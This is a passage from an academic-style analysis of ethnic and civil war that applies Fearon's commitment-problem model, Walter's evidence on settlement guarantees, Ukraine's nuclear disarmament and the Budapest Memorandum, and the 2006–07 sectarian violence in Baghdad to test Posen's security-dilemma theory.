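The explanations of Croatia's war discussed so far depend on people misjudging their neighbours or on leaders wanting territory. The political scientist James Fearon proposed one that requires neither. In *Commitment Problems and the Spread of Ethnic Conflict* (1998), he argued that a minority may go to war early even when it correctly judges that the majority has no present plan to harm it. The minority fears what the majority might do later, once the majority has built an army and a police force and the minority can no longer resist.

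Fearon's chapter appeared in *The International Spread of Ethnic Conflict*, a collection edited by Lake and Rothchild. He was among the contributors who thought that the ethnic wars of the time were mainly local and broke out in many places at once for similar but largely independent reasons. The collapse of an empire could produce that pattern without contagion, since it leaves many minorities each facing a new majority at about the same time.

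### When reading the other side correctly does not help

Lake and Rothchild, summarising Fearon, treat peaceful relations between groups as a contract, written or unwritten, about rights, offices and resources. Such a contract lasts because it contains safeguards. A minority may hold a veto over government policy, control an important part of the economy, as the Chinese do in Malaysia, or have its own members in the police, as Croatia's Serbs did before 1990. These safeguards depend on a balance of power, which can shift. In Lebanon it shifted because some communities grew faster than others. When a state breaks up, the balance can shift very quickly because each group's relative size now depends on the population of a smaller country.

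A minority that expects to grow weaker therefore faces a commitment problem, however sincere the majority's promises are. Two harmless groups in a security dilemma would relax if they knew each other's intentions, but Fearon's minority could know the majority's intentions perfectly and still decide to fight. Inspections, or the talks about history that Posen suggested, can help with uncertainty, but they don't help a group that is about to lose its ability to defend itself. In practice the two problems usually occur together, and a villager who says "they will come for us one day" could be describing either. A change of government offers a partial test. If a plainly moderate leader takes office and the minority calms down, uncertainty was probably the main problem. If the minority keeps arming because power is still shifting, Fearon's account fits better.

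In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) warned that commitment problems explain little if the term covers every case in which somebody could not make a binding promise. He traced several apparently different cases, including preventive war and pre-emptive attack, to a single mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. He also argued that disputes over indivisible things, such as a holy city, are really commitment problems. The two sides could avoid war by drawing lots for the city, but the loser would have no reason to honour the result.

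### A simplified version of the model

A short formula captures the core of the argument. It simplifies Fearon's own model, and the numbers are invented. Let everything in dispute, now and in the future, be worth 1. The minority fights now if

*p*₁ − *c* > (1 − *d*) + *d* × max(0, *p*₂ − *c*)

The left side is what the minority can expect from war today. It wins everything with probability *p*₁ and loses *c* by fighting, whether or not it wins. The right side is the most the majority can offer. A share *d* of the total value lies in the future, and the majority can hand over all of the rest, 1 − *d*, now. But later it will give the minority only what the minority could then get by fighting, *p*₂ − *c*, where *p*₂ is the minority's later chance of winning. If that figure is negative, the minority's threat to fight is not credible and it gets nothing, so the formula takes the larger of zero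 and *p*₂ − *c*.

Suppose the minority has an even chance of winning a war now (*p*₁ = 0.5) but will have only a one-in-ten chance later (*p*₂ = 0.1), with *c* = 0.15 and *d* = 0.9. War now is worth 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. The best offer is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.10, so the minority fights.

Giving the minority a permanent 40% share would leave both sides better off than going to war would. The minority would have 0.40 and the majority 0.60, while each can expect only 0.35 from war. But once the minority had grown weak, the majority could take back the 40%, and the minority would lose even more by resisting. Both sides can foresee this, so the deal fails even though neither has misjudged the other.

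If a guarantor keeps the minority's later chance at 0.45, the value of the offer rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.37. This is slightly more than the 0.35 from fighting, so the minority accepts. Small changes in the guarantor's support can reverse this result.

| Situation | Chance now (*p*₁) | Chance later (*p*₂) | War now | Best offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantor | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.10 | War |
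| Guarantor keeps the later chance high | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.37 | Peace |
| Guarantor offers slightly less protection | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.325 | War |
| Outsider also strengthens the minority now | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.37 | War |

The last row shows how a patron can do harm by sending weapons that help more today than they will later. The minority's choice also depends on whether it expects the guarantor to stay. If the guarantor's departure would return *p*₂ to 0.1, peace is the better choice only if the minority thinks the guarantor is at least 93% likely to remain. The exact threshold depends on the invented numbers, but it suggests why Posen, and Lake and Rothchild, were wary of guarantees that might not last.

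### Guarantees in forty-one civil wars

The best-known evidence comes from Barbara Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997). Between 1940 and 1990, 55% of wars between states ended at the bargaining table, but only 20% of civil wars did. Walter argues that states can make peace and keep their armies, while the parties to a civil war have to disarm and merge their forces when no neutral police or courts exist to protect them. The peace agreement therefore causes both sides to lose power in the way Fearon's minority fears. Robert Mugabe, who led one of the guerrilla movements in Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), made the same point in 1977. He said he would rather let the white leader, Ian Smith, have every seat in parliament while the guerrillas controlled the army than win a majority of seats while Smith kept the army.

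Walter examined 41 civil wars, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. She counted a settlement as successful if the parties had drafted it together, the opposition survived as a bargaining force, and the peace lasted at least five years. She counted several kinds of foreign commitment as guarantees, from a leader's public promise, which she rated weak, to a force of at least 500 soldiers, to one of 10,000 or more.

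All six wars with a guarantee ended in a successful settlement, compared with two of the 35 without one. This exaggerates the contrast, because most of the 35 never reached serious talks. Counting only the 17 wars that did, all six with a guarantee were settled successfully, compared with two of the 11 without one. The two exceptions, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, fit her reasoning fairly well. Neither side had an organised army of its own to give up, so a settlement exposed nobody to a surprise attack. But these cases also show that a guarantee is not strictly necessary, contrary to her conclusion.

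She also tested other explanations. Long and deadly wars were more likely to reach negotiations, but those negotiations were no more likely to succeed. Ethnic wars were no harder to settle than others, and having a mediator made no significant difference. Apart from guarantees, only a military stalemate helped predict which talks would succeed. A stalemate may reassure both sides about the future because it suggests that neither can quickly overpower the other.

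Outsiders may offer guarantees only where peace is already likely. To address this objection, Walter looked separately at the 17 wars with talks, where the link remained strong, and read the history of the negotiations. In several cases the parties had settled their political differences and still would not go ahead without protection. In Uganda in 1985, they agreed to share power and build a joint army, but Britain and Canada declined to join the peacekeeping force and the deal collapsed. This is good evidence that the parties cared about guarantees, though foreign governments may still have avoided the hardest cases.

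Walter's perfect score also depends on two debatable classifications. In August 1979 the factions in Chad signed an agreement that promised a peacekeeping force from Guinea, Benin and Congo. The force did not arrive on time, and the new government had broken down by March 1980. Walter treats this as a case without a guarantee, but the parties signed expecting one, so it could equally count as a guarantee that failed. She counts Lebanon's 1976 settlement as a success, although Syrian troops were fighting Christian militias there by 1978 and most histories date the end of the war to 1990. If both cases count as failed guarantees, the score becomes five out of seven with a guarantee and two out of ten without. The difference is still large, but it comes from only 17 wars.

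Events after 1990 raised further doubts. Walter developed her argument in *Committing to Peace*, which holds that a settlement needs both outside protection while the fighters disarm and a guaranteed share of power in the first government afterwards. Rwanda's 1993 peace agreement provided for shared power and brought in about 2,500 UN troops, many more than the 500 in her earlier definition, but it ended in genocide the next year. Walter could fairly reply that those troops had no mandate to fight for the agreement, and that she had always said a guarantor must be willing to use force. But it is hard to judge whether a guarantor is willing to use force until that willingness is tested.

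In *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America*, Mark Peceny and William Stanley question whether peace settlements need forceful guarantees. El Salvador's 1992 settlement lasted even though the UN mission there could observe and report but not compel anyone to comply. They attribute much of this success to the former enemies adopting liberal political practices, with international encouragement. In their account, people's aims can change during a peace process, whereas in Fearon's model they are fixed.

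### Whether the assumptions hold

The model assumes that the minority sees the shift in power coming. A slow decline is much less dangerous, because the majority can compensate the minority for each small loss as it occurs. With the numbers above, a fall from 0.5 to 0.45 would leave the peace intact without a guarantor. Collapsing empires are dangerous because a new government may start with almost no army and acquire one within months. Fearon and Laitin, in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), studied 161 countries from 1945 to 1999 and found that newly independent states were much more likely to fall into civil war in their first two years. The commitment argument predicts this, but so does their own explanation, which centres on weak states that cannot suppress rebels.

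The minority may fight even if it isn't certain that its chances will drop. If it expected them either to stay at 0.5 or to drop to 0.1, it would fight once it thought the drop was more than about 21% likely. Uncertainty therefore matters again, but it is now about future strength rather than present intentions.

The danger comes from a change in strength, so weakness alone should not cause a war. In *Ethnic Bargaining in the Shadow of Third-Party Intervention*, Cetinyan (2002) reported that weak ethnic groups rebel about as often as strong ones. He argued that a group's power, including any help it can expect from abroad, affects how well the state treats it but not how likely it is to rebel. This is compatible with Fearon's argument, since both sides can account for a stable imbalance in their bargain from the start.

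Another assumption is that partial autonomy cannot bind the majority. Sudan is the best test among Walter's cases. The 1972 agreement gave the south its own regional government and tax revenue, and it divided the army's southern command equally between northerners and southerners. The outside guarantee was little more than a promise from Haile Selassie, the emperor of Ethiopia, whom his own army overthrew in 1974. The peace still lasted until 1983, which suggests that the southern soldiers protected it better than the emperor had. Autonomy bound the majority for about a decade, but mainly because the south kept some armed strength. The peace broke down when the government tried to remove that protection by moving southern troops to the north, and then abolished the southern region. *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War*, by Julian Wucherpfennig, supports this interpretation. It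 finds that governments share power strategically, when they anticipate conflict, so they have less reason to go on sharing it when the danger passes.

Full independence would solve the problem more completely, because each side would keep its own army. Chapman and Roeder (2007) defend partition on related grounds and argue that it keeps the peace better than autonomy within one state. Most scholars and policymakers reject partition, as do governments fighting separatists. Only one of the seven separatist wars in Walter's data ended in a settlement, and that settlement kept Sudan whole. She suggests that governments fear giving up territory would make them look weak to their other rivals.

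The model also leaves out emigration. If members of the minority could leave later and keep something worth at least 28% of the stake, peace would be their better choice on the numbers above, even without a guarantor. The Rhodesian settlement of 1979 gave both sides such an escape. White settlers could hold British citizenship, and many of the guerrillas' assembly camps were close to the borders with Zambia and Mozambique. But a farmer whose wealth is in land would lose much of it by leaving, emigration offers little to a leader whose power depends on a territory, and a state that loses its protector cannot emigrate at all.

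## Russia and Ukraine after the Soviet collapse

At the end of 1991 Ukraine faced a choice much like that of Fearon's minority. It was weaker than Russia, but the nuclear weapons on its soil might offset that. Both Russia and the United States wanted Ukraine to hand them over in return for promises. Posen treated Russia and Ukraine as his peaceful case, in contrast to Croatia, but he also described what might end the peace. He published these forecasts in early 1993, before the long-range warheads had left Ukraine, so they are a fairer test of his argument than wars whose outcome he already knew.

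### Warheads, codes and oaths

The Soviet Union left about 29,000 nuclear weapons in four new states, more than two-thirds of them in Russia. *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn 2022) lists Ukraine's share as 176 intercontinental missiles carrying 1,240 warheads, 44 long-range bombers with about 600 nuclear cruise missiles, and some 2,600 tactical weapons (smaller arms for use on or near a battlefield). Kazakhstan had 104 intercontinental missiles and Belarus 81. Ukraine's roughly 1,900 strategic (long-range) warheads were considerably more than Britain, France and China had combined, according to *The Trilateral Process* (2011) by Steven Pifer, who had worked on the negotiations with Ukraine as an American diplomat.

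Tactical nuclear weapons were the first to leave Ukraine, which agreed in December 1991 to send them all to Russia by the following May. Moscow worried that a field commander might be able to use one without permission. Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues (2025) debate this risk with the historian Mariana Budjeryn in *Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal*, a forum on her book about Ukraine's disarmament. Budjeryn had written that all Soviet tactical weapons had code locks against unauthorised use. Polina Sinovets cites a Russian general who said Russia's own forces did not have a full set of locks until 1993, and Budjeryn accepts that it is an open question whether all the weapons in Ukraine had them.

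Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, suspended the transfers in February 1992, during a quarrel with Russia over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet. Russian officials responded by threatening to destroy the remaining weapons where they stood. Ukraine's defence ministry, where Russia still had considerable influence, then resumed the shipments without the civilian leaders' consent, and the tactical weapons had left Ukraine by May.

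The strategic warheads stayed longer, and control over them was split. Launching a missile from Ukraine required unlocking the central authorisation system with a briefcase, a physical key and a six-digit code, which only Russia's president had. Kravchuk asked Ukrainian specialists for a "blocking button" that would let him stop a launch, but they could not build one. Instead he shared a spoken code with General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, who commanded the missile army in Ukraine and was not supposed to carry out an order from Moscow without it. This arrangement, which no crisis ever tested, gave Kravchuk a veto for as long as the general chose to respect it.

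Budjeryn wrote in her book that Moscow kept physical control of the three central warhead stores in Ukraine. Pifer objected that Ukrainian officials had told the Americans in autumn 1993 that Ukrainian personnel ran these sites alone, and that retired Russian officers had later confirmed this to him. Budjeryn conceded the error in her reply to Pifer and colleagues. According to a memoir by a former missile commander, which she obtained only after her book went to print, the stores became part of Ukraine's armed forces in 1992. She thinks this gave Ukraine more say than historians had recognised, though it did little to change the reasons for giving up the weapons.

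The evidence about the officers' loyalties is less clear. Ukrainian officials told the Americans that everyone serving in Ukraine, except in the Black Sea Fleet, had sworn loyalty to the new state in 1992. Budjeryn's book says that the senior missile commanders did not swear until February 1994, and Pifer writes that he is unsure how to interpret the discrepancy. If the later date is right and applies to Mikhtyuk, Kravchuk's veto depended for about two years on a general who had not sworn loyalty to Ukraine.

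Ukraine also inherited much of the expertise, since its design bureaus and factories had produced 70% of the Soviet Union's land-based strategic missiles. But it could not enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium, so it had no way to replace warheads as they aged. It got only as far as a feasibility study for an enrichment plant, and its economy was shrinking too fast to pay for one.

### The Black Sea Fleet

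The fleet at Sevastopol, in Crimea, caused more open confrontation than the warheads did. It was old, and counts of its ships ranged from about 300 to 635. Felgenhauer (1999), in *Ukraine, Russia, and the Black Sea Fleet Accords*, argues that the ships always mattered less than Russia's desire for a naval presence and a base in the south, and Ukraine's desire to establish that Crimea, which the Soviet leadership had transferred from Russia in 1954, was its own territory.

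In April 1992 Ukraine announced that it was forming a navy in Crimea, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin ordered the Black Sea Fleet to raise the Russian naval flag. In early July the Ukrainian government said that 97% of the fleet's officers had sworn allegiance to Ukraine, which is hard to reconcile with what its officials told the Americans a year later. Ukrainian sailors seized a naval garrison in Sevastopol, and Russian sailors took it back. A week later a frigate raised the Ukrainian flag, left a training exercise and sailed for Odessa, pursued by ships and aircraft. The two presidents put the fleet under joint command that August and cancelled the oaths, but the incidents continued. In April 1994 a Russian research ship left Odessa with navigational and marine equipment worth $10 million. Ukrainian commandos then raided a maintenance base near the city, and Russian units in Crimea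 went on combat alert.

These were small-scale versions of the seizures that Posen expected after a collapse. They did not set off a spiral, largely because Kravchuk and Yeltsin kept intervening to stop them. Neither government was in a good position to fight, and Ukraine owed Russia more than $3 billion for oil and gas.

The debt helped produce a settlement. In 1995 the two sides agreed to split the fleet equally, with Russia then buying back enough ships to hold 81.7% and leave Ukraine with 18.3%. Zablotskyi, a Ukrainian naval analyst, counts 388 vessels for Russia and 137 for Ukraine, or about 26% for Ukraine, so the percentages and the totals probably cover different kinds of vessel. FAS, an American research organisation, reports that Ukraine kept about half of the shore facilities. Under the final accords of 28 May 1997, Russia leased three harbours and two airfields for 20 years at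 $97.75 million a year. Russia also credited Ukraine with $526 million for ships and $200 million for nuclear weapons that Russia had removed in 1992. Most of this went towards Ukraine's debt. In return for the base, Russia accepted that Crimea and Sevastopol belonged to Ukraine.

### What Posen forecast

Posen had several reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons to expect peace. Russians and Ukrainians had no memory of slaughtering each other, although he worried that Ukrainians might come to blame Russians, rather than the Communist Party, for the famine of the early 1930s. Ukraine's 12 million Russians were 21% of its population, and many lived near the Russian border, where Russia could protect them later if it had to. Russia had at least three times Ukraine's population and wealth, so it did not need to act before its advantage disappeared. Also, no armed bands had appeared.

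The warheads gave Russia a further reason for restraint. He accepted that Moscow probably controlled their use, but a Russian attack, or even a nationalist campaign for one, could provoke Ukrainians to seize them. Many Ukrainians had served as Soviet officers and knew a lot about such weapons, so Russia could not be sure that the attempt would fail. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance", a phrase from the strategist Thomas Schelling.

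If the warheads left Ukraine, he expected Russia to become stronger and Ukraine more nationalistic, because the Ukrainian army could stand up to Russia's only if it was better motivated. He thought Russian nationalists "may become much more assertive" once the last warhead was gone, and he called a security guarantee "an unlikely substitute" for a Ukrainian deterrent. He therefore wanted the West to spread the removal over as many years as the existing arms treaty allowed. He added that Ukraine's promise to disarm gave even nationalist Russians a reason to postpone aggression, since it would be less risky after the weapons were gone. He gave no date and did not say that war was likely.

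### The promises at Budapest

In return for its strategic warheads, Ukraine asked for security guarantees, payment for the uranium in the warheads, money to dismantle the missiles and silos, and acceptable terms for the process. Kravchuk, Yeltsin and US President Bill Clinton settled these points in Moscow on 14 January 1994. Russia would supply reactor fuel worth as much as the uranium, and the United States would help pay for the dismantling. The National Security Archive's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024) describes the bargain as deteriorating warheads in exchange for reactor fuel, relief from oil and gas debts, and international standing.

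The security terms were the weakest part. Russia, Britain and the United States signed them in Budapest on 5 December 1994, when Ukraine joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. The United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994) has six points. The three powers promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to threaten or use force against it, not to coerce it economically, and not to use nuclear weapons against it unless it attacked as an ally of a nuclear power. They also promised to seek help for Ukraine from the UN Security Council if it was attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons. All four countries would consult if questions arose about these commitments.

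The Budapest Memorandum did not oblige anyone to fight for Ukraine, arm it or punish an attacker. Its promise to go to the Security Council did not cover a conventional invasion, and Russia could veto the council's decisions anyway. Ukraine therefore had no guarantor in Fearon's sense, and the most likely attacker, Russia, was one of the countries giving the assurances.

American officials knew they were offering less than Ukraine wanted. In *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief*, Bogden (2023) quotes a note that Nicholas Burns, then on the National Security Council staff, wrote on a 1992 memo about Ukrainian requests for a guarantee: "We cannot give them what they want". In March 1994 Strobe Talbott, a senior State Department official, asked the secretary of state what they would do if Russia invaded Ukraine. Pifer maintains that officials in both Washington and Kyiv failed to foresee what Russia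 would do. These documents suggest that some Americans considered the possibility of an invasion, though not necessarily that they expected one.

The last nuclear warheads in Ukraine had left for Russia by 1 June 1996. In early 2014 Russian troops, some of them from the leased base at Sevastopol, seized Crimea, and Russia instigated fighting in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine. Ukraine registered the Budapest Memorandum with the United Nations that October, after Russia had broken it. In February 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion.

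### Whether events proved him right

Posen was right about guarantees. The assurances did not prevent either attack. Britain and the United States sent weapons and money after 2022, but they had not promised either in Budapest, and Washington said at the outset that it would not send troops.

The order of events also gives him some general support, since Ukraine gave up its warheads and Russia attacked afterwards, but the events of the 1990s support him less. In October 1996, four months after the last warhead left, the lower house of Russia's parliament voted to rescind the agreement on dividing the fleet and declared that Russia would never give up Sevastopol. This looks like the boldness he predicted, but the warheads had not restrained the nationalists in July 1993 either, when Ukraine still had all its strategic warheads and Russia's parliament voted 166 to 0 to declare Sevastopol part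 of Russia. Yeltsin said he was ashamed of that vote, and he ignored parliament's later demands too. His government then recognised Crimea as Ukrainian less than a year after Ukraine gave up the last of the weapons that were supposed to protect it.

Russia may have been too weak to exploit its advantage in 1997, since its army had just lost a war in Chechnya, and Posen's point about postponing aggression allows for a delay. But 18 years passed between the removal of the last warhead from Ukraine and the seizure of Crimea, and an argument that allows for a delay of any length is hard to disprove. In those years Russia recovered economically, Vladimir Putin replaced Yeltsin, and Ukraine moved closer to the West. Any of these could explain the timing better than the removal of the warheads does. The delay is an even greater problem for the idea of emerging anarchy, which places the danger in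 the first months and years after a collapse.

His forecast about Ukrainian nationalism was less accurate. In the summer of 1994, after Ukraine had agreed to give up the warheads, its voters replaced Kravchuk with Leonid Kuchma, who campaigned for better relations with Russia and won more than 80% of the vote in Crimea. Calls for Crimea to join Russia then faded. Ukrainian national feeling hardened much later, mainly in response to Russia's attacks.

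Like Ukraine, Kazakhstan gave up a large arsenal and had a large Russian population near the border, but Russia has not invaded it. Pifer and colleagues cite Budjeryn's finding that each country's readiness to disarm depended heavily on its relations with Russia. Kazakhstan, unlike Ukraine, stayed close to Moscow. Disarmament may have made it less risky for Russia to attack Ukraine, but Kazakhstan's case shows that disarmament alone was not enough to cause an attack.

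### Whether Ukraine could have kept a deterrent

Posen's argument relied on the risk that Ukraine would seize the weapons, not on Ukraine having a working arsenal. The standard objection, that Ukraine never had a deterrent to lose because it could not launch the missiles, is therefore true but does not fully answer him. Budjeryn's correction about the warhead stores supports his argument, since Ukrainian personnel already held the warheads he imagined them seizing. However, the tactical weapons, which would have been the easiest to use and may have lacked locks, had left Ukraine almost a year before his article appeared.

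Bogden goes further and argues that Ukraine could have become a nuclear power. He cites a memo in which James Woolsey, later director of the CIA, judged Ukraine's military industry "capable of supporting a nuclear-armed state". He also quotes Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet Union's last foreign minister and by then the leader of Georgia, who told Kravchuk in April 1993 that even one nuclear missile would safeguard Ukraine's independence. Shevardnadze knew Moscow well and said he had read secret Soviet plans for breaking up the republics by force. But his remark was about what would frighten the Kremlin and didn't address whether Ukraine could build or maintain such a missile. Woolsey's judgement is compatible with Budjeryn's if it refers to missile factories and engineers. Ukraine had both but lacked the means to make new warheads.

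Keeping the weapons would also have hurt Ukraine. According to Pifer, it would have lost its partnership with the United States, a formal relationship with NATO, Western aid, and support for loans it badly needed. Budjeryn similarly writes that a Ukraine with nuclear weapons would have been a different country. It might have been poorer and more isolated, with ageing warheads and a hostile Russia next door.

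An attempt by Ukraine to bypass the launch codes could itself have been dangerous, because Russia would have had a strong reason to act before Ukraine succeeded. Russia's threat in 1992 to destroy tactical weapons on Ukrainian soil suggests that warheads open to seizure can provoke an attack as well as deter one. Posen expected a crisis of this kind to make both governments cautious, as Cold War crises had. He may have been right, but the countries in those crises already controlled their weapons.

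For these reasons the warheads probably did little to protect Ukraine in the 1990s, and there is no good evidence that Ukraine could have turned them into a deterrent that still worked in 2014. With such a deterrent, Ukraine would have been much harder to invade. Russia's own arsenal had a similar deterrent effect, since fear of escalation helped keep Western troops out of the war.

### Fear or ambition

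Even Posen's peaceful case contained a motive for predation from the beginning, because Russian nationalists wanted Crimea. In a note to his article, Posen doubted that they feared for the Russians there, who were a clear majority and lived in a place that was easy to defend. He thought they wanted Crimea because Russians regarded its conquest from the Turks as a national achievement. He also saw some strategic motives, since whoever held Crimea and the fleet could dominate Ukraine's trade through Odessa.

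Russia's government has described its later wars as defensive, citing the prospect of Ukraine joining NATO. Posen's theory can accommodate this explanation, because he warned that Russia might consider preventive action if Ukraine found powerful allies while Russia became isolated. Such a fear may have influenced the timing, but it does not explain why Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 or claimed four more Ukrainian regions in September 2022, since a state that only wanted Ukraine to stay neutral did not need to take its territory.

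If Russia's aims were mainly predatory, that seems to support Posen's forecast about the warheads but weaken his wider theory. A state that wants its neighbour's land will be bolder when the neighbour is weaker, whether or not there is a security dilemma. His warning about disarmament was a claim about deterrence and did not depend on the idea of emerging anarchy.

### When possession, control and know-how are split

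The disputes of the 1990s were most dangerous over assets that a small group could seize and use by itself. A crew that controlled a frigate could sail it away, and the struggle over the fleet led people to seize bases, chase ships and go on combat alert. There were no such clashes over the strategic warheads. Moscow had the codes but needed Ukrainian officers to obey it, while Ukraine had the officers and the storage sites but not the codes. Each could obstruct the other, but neither could gain much from a sudden seizure. A small group could more easily have taken and used tactical weapons without locks, which helps explain why Russia hurried to remove them.

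A split like this is stable only while the country holding the weapons cannot supply what it lacks. Ukraine had skilled engineers, so with enough money and time it might have found a way round the codes and built the plants it needed. A country with a stronger economy might have tried, which would have given its neighbours a motive for preventive war. Ukraine had reason to sell early, because the warheads were wearing out and would be worth less every year. Meanwhile, foreign anxiety about the warheads increased what Ukraine could get for them. Pifer thinks Washington's preoccupation with them in 1992 and 1993 may have led some Ukrainians to value them more highly as a bargaining chip.

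Because Ukraine had custody of the nuclear weapons without control over them, it could bargain with them but not fight with them. Russia could deliver reactor fuel, and the United States could pay to demolish silos, within a few years of the agreement. But the promise to respect Ukraine's borders had to hold indefinitely, and Russia broke it in 2014, after Ukraine had handed over everything it could have withheld in response.

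## Mixed settlement and violence in Baghdad and Punjab

Russia and Ukraine had a recognised border between them, and each had a president who could restrain his own sailors. In Baghdad after 2003 and Punjab in 1947, people who feared each other often lived in neighbouring streets or villages, and nobody could reliably restrain the armed men among them. Posen expected such places to give attackers the greatest advantage, because small, isolated groups are hard to defend and a few determined fighters can drive them out. Two studies test this military part of his theory with far more data than he had. One examines why killings in Iraq fell in 2007, and the other examines why some districts lost more of their minorities than others when Britain left India.

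### Baghdad without an army

On 23 May 2003, about six weeks after American troops took Baghdad, Paul Bremer, the head of the occupation authority, dissolved the Iraqi army, the defence ministry and the intelligence services. Most soldiers had already gone home during the invasion, so the order mainly stopped them from coming back. It left several hundred thousand trained men without jobs. Weapons were easy to find because looters were emptying the old army's depots, which the Americans had too few troops to guard.

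The Americans, with roughly 140,000 soldiers, were responsible for the safety of about 25 million people. They were mostly fighting Sunni insurgents, and until 2007 they generally lived in large fortified bases and patrolled in vehicles. Residents looked to local armed groups for protection. In Shia areas this was often the Jaish al-Mahdi, or Mahdi Army, a militia loyal to the cleric Muqtada al-Sadr. In Sunni areas insurgents and al-Qaida in Iraq offered protection on harsh terms. The new Iraqi forces were less able to provide it. *The Surge Revisited* (Collins 2013) describes them in 2006 as ill-trained, relatively few and often caught up in sectarian rivalries.

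The worst sectarian killing began almost three years after Bremer's order, when al-Qaida in Iraq bombed a Shia shrine at Samarra in February 2006. Dissolving the army therefore made a war between neighbourhoods possible but did not start one by itself. The delay also gave the militias time to organise.

### Kaufmann's case for separation

*Possible and Impossible Solutions to Ethnic Civil Wars* (Kaufmann 1996) uses reasoning like Posen's to argue that an ethnic civil war can end stably only when the opposing groups live apart, in enclaves they can defend. Atrocities harden people's identities, so politicians can no longer win support from the other group. While the groups remain mixed, each settlement is a target for one side and a possible base for the other, and neither side can safely disarm first. Separation reduces both the incentive and the opportunity to attack.

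Kaufmann thought this remedy could apply whatever had caused the war. Even if politicians had started it to keep their jobs, as Gagnon says of Serbia, the killing would still have made mixed towns unsafe. He wanted outside forces to organise the movement of people, because otherwise the fighters would do it themselves and many more people would die. In *When All Else Fails* (1998) he limited the proposal to the most extreme cases, where massive violence was almost certain and separation was the lesser evil.

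Comparisons between countries have not settled the matter. Sambanis (2000), in *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic War*, found that partition did not make a lasting peace more likely. *Partitioning to Peace*, a later analysis, puts more weight on whether a partition separates the populations. This is reasonable, since a new border that leaves large minorities on both sides does not test Kaufmann's claim. Baghdad is a closer test because its people separated street by street while soldiers recorded the violence.

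### Where the fighting went

*Testing the Surge* (Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro, 2012) examines why Iraqi civilian deaths fell from more than 1,700 in May 2007 to about 500 that December, and to around 200 a month from mid-2008 to mid-2011. It uses the American-led coalition's records of 193,264 violent incidents between 2004 and 2008, data on 59,245 civilian deaths from Iraq Body Count, an organisation that tracks casualties, and interviews with 70 coalition officers. The interviews covered 22 of the 25 districts where 90% of the incidents recorded in 2006 took place.

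Biddle and his co-authors compared four explanations for the fall in violence. Many Americans credited the "surge", a reinforcement of about 30,000 soldiers whom General David Petraeus moved out of the big bases to protect civilians directly. Others credited the Awakening, in which Sunni tribes and insurgents turned against al-Qaida in Iraq. The United States paid members $300 a month each to serve as local guards, called the Sons of Iraq. According to the cleansing thesis, which is close to Kaufmann's argument, violence ended because Sunnis and Shias no longer lived together. Biddle and his co-authors preferred a combination in which the surge and the Awakening each made the other effective.

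Anbar, an almost entirely Sunni province in the west, is a problem for the cleansing thesis. Much of Iraq's violence in 2005 and 2006 took place there, although it had no mixed population to separate. For most of 2006, insurgents carried out more attacks in Sunni districts than in mixed ones, and violence began to fall eight months earlier in the Sunni districts.

In Baghdad, the thesis fits only the first stage of the violence. After the Samarra bombing, the Mahdi Army expanded from Sadr City, its base in the north-east, into Shia districts across the Tigris. From there its fighters drove Sunnis out of the mixed neighbourhoods of Hurriyah, Shula and Washash, and by October 2006 much of northern Baghdad was Shia. The fighting continued, though it should have died down if mixing had been the problem. The militia used the districts it had cleared as bases for attacks on Sunni ones, advancing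 from Washash into Mansour and from Shula and Hurriyah into Adel and Ghazaliyah. It emptied Sunni apartment blocks and moved Shia squatters in.

In early 2006, the Sunni districts of Karkh and Mansour formed a continuous area of 10 to 20 square miles with more than 1.5 million people. By mid-2007 the Mahdi Army had cleared perhaps half of it. The killing was concentrated along the edge of this advance, while mixed areas farther away were relatively quiet. When violence fell in 2007, the militia still had plenty of Sunni territory to attack.

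This account of Baghdad comes entirely from interviews with American officers, not from a statistical test. The officers could see where the front line was and who was leaving, but they were poorly placed to know what militiamen intended. The researchers accept that fear may have helped cause the violence. They argue that separation gave the fighters no reason to stop in mid-2007, whether they were afraid or greedy, but they do not present their findings as a general refutation of security-dilemma theory.

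### What stopped it

The researchers compared the trend in violence in 38 areas during the three months before the Sons of Iraq guards appeared and the three months after. Violence had been falling by an average of 2.5 percentage points a month, measured against each area's worst month, and afterwards it fell by 5.8 points a month. The trend improved in 24 of the 38 areas.

Sunni groups had tried at least four times between 2004 and early 2006 to break with al-Qaida in Iraq, and each attempt failed. In 2004 the United States assigned only a dozen special forces soldiers to the Albu Nimr tribe, and al-Qaida killed many of the tribe's men. In late 2005, 17 tribal elders formed the Anbar People's Council, which had wider support than the tribe that later began the successful Awakening. By the end of January 2006, al-Qaida had killed almost half of the founding elders and the council had disbanded.

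These people had already decided to change sides. They needed somebody to protect them while they did it, much as Walter's rebels needed protection while they disarmed, so better information about the Americans' intentions would not have saved them. The guards who survived in 2007 had American soldiers nearby who could defend them.

### Objections to the Baghdad findings

Hagan, Kaiser and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Synergy Thesis in Iraq*, think the study gives the Sons of Iraq too much credit for ending the violence and al-Sadr, who declared a ceasefire in August 2007, too little. They point out that eight of the 24 areas that support the study's argument were already becoming calmer before the Sons of Iraq appeared there. Without those eight, the share of supporting areas drops from 63% to 42%. Biddle and colleagues replied that their critics had reassessed only cases that favoured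 the argument, and had judged them by eye. The study's result held for every interval Biddle and colleagues tried between two and twelve months.

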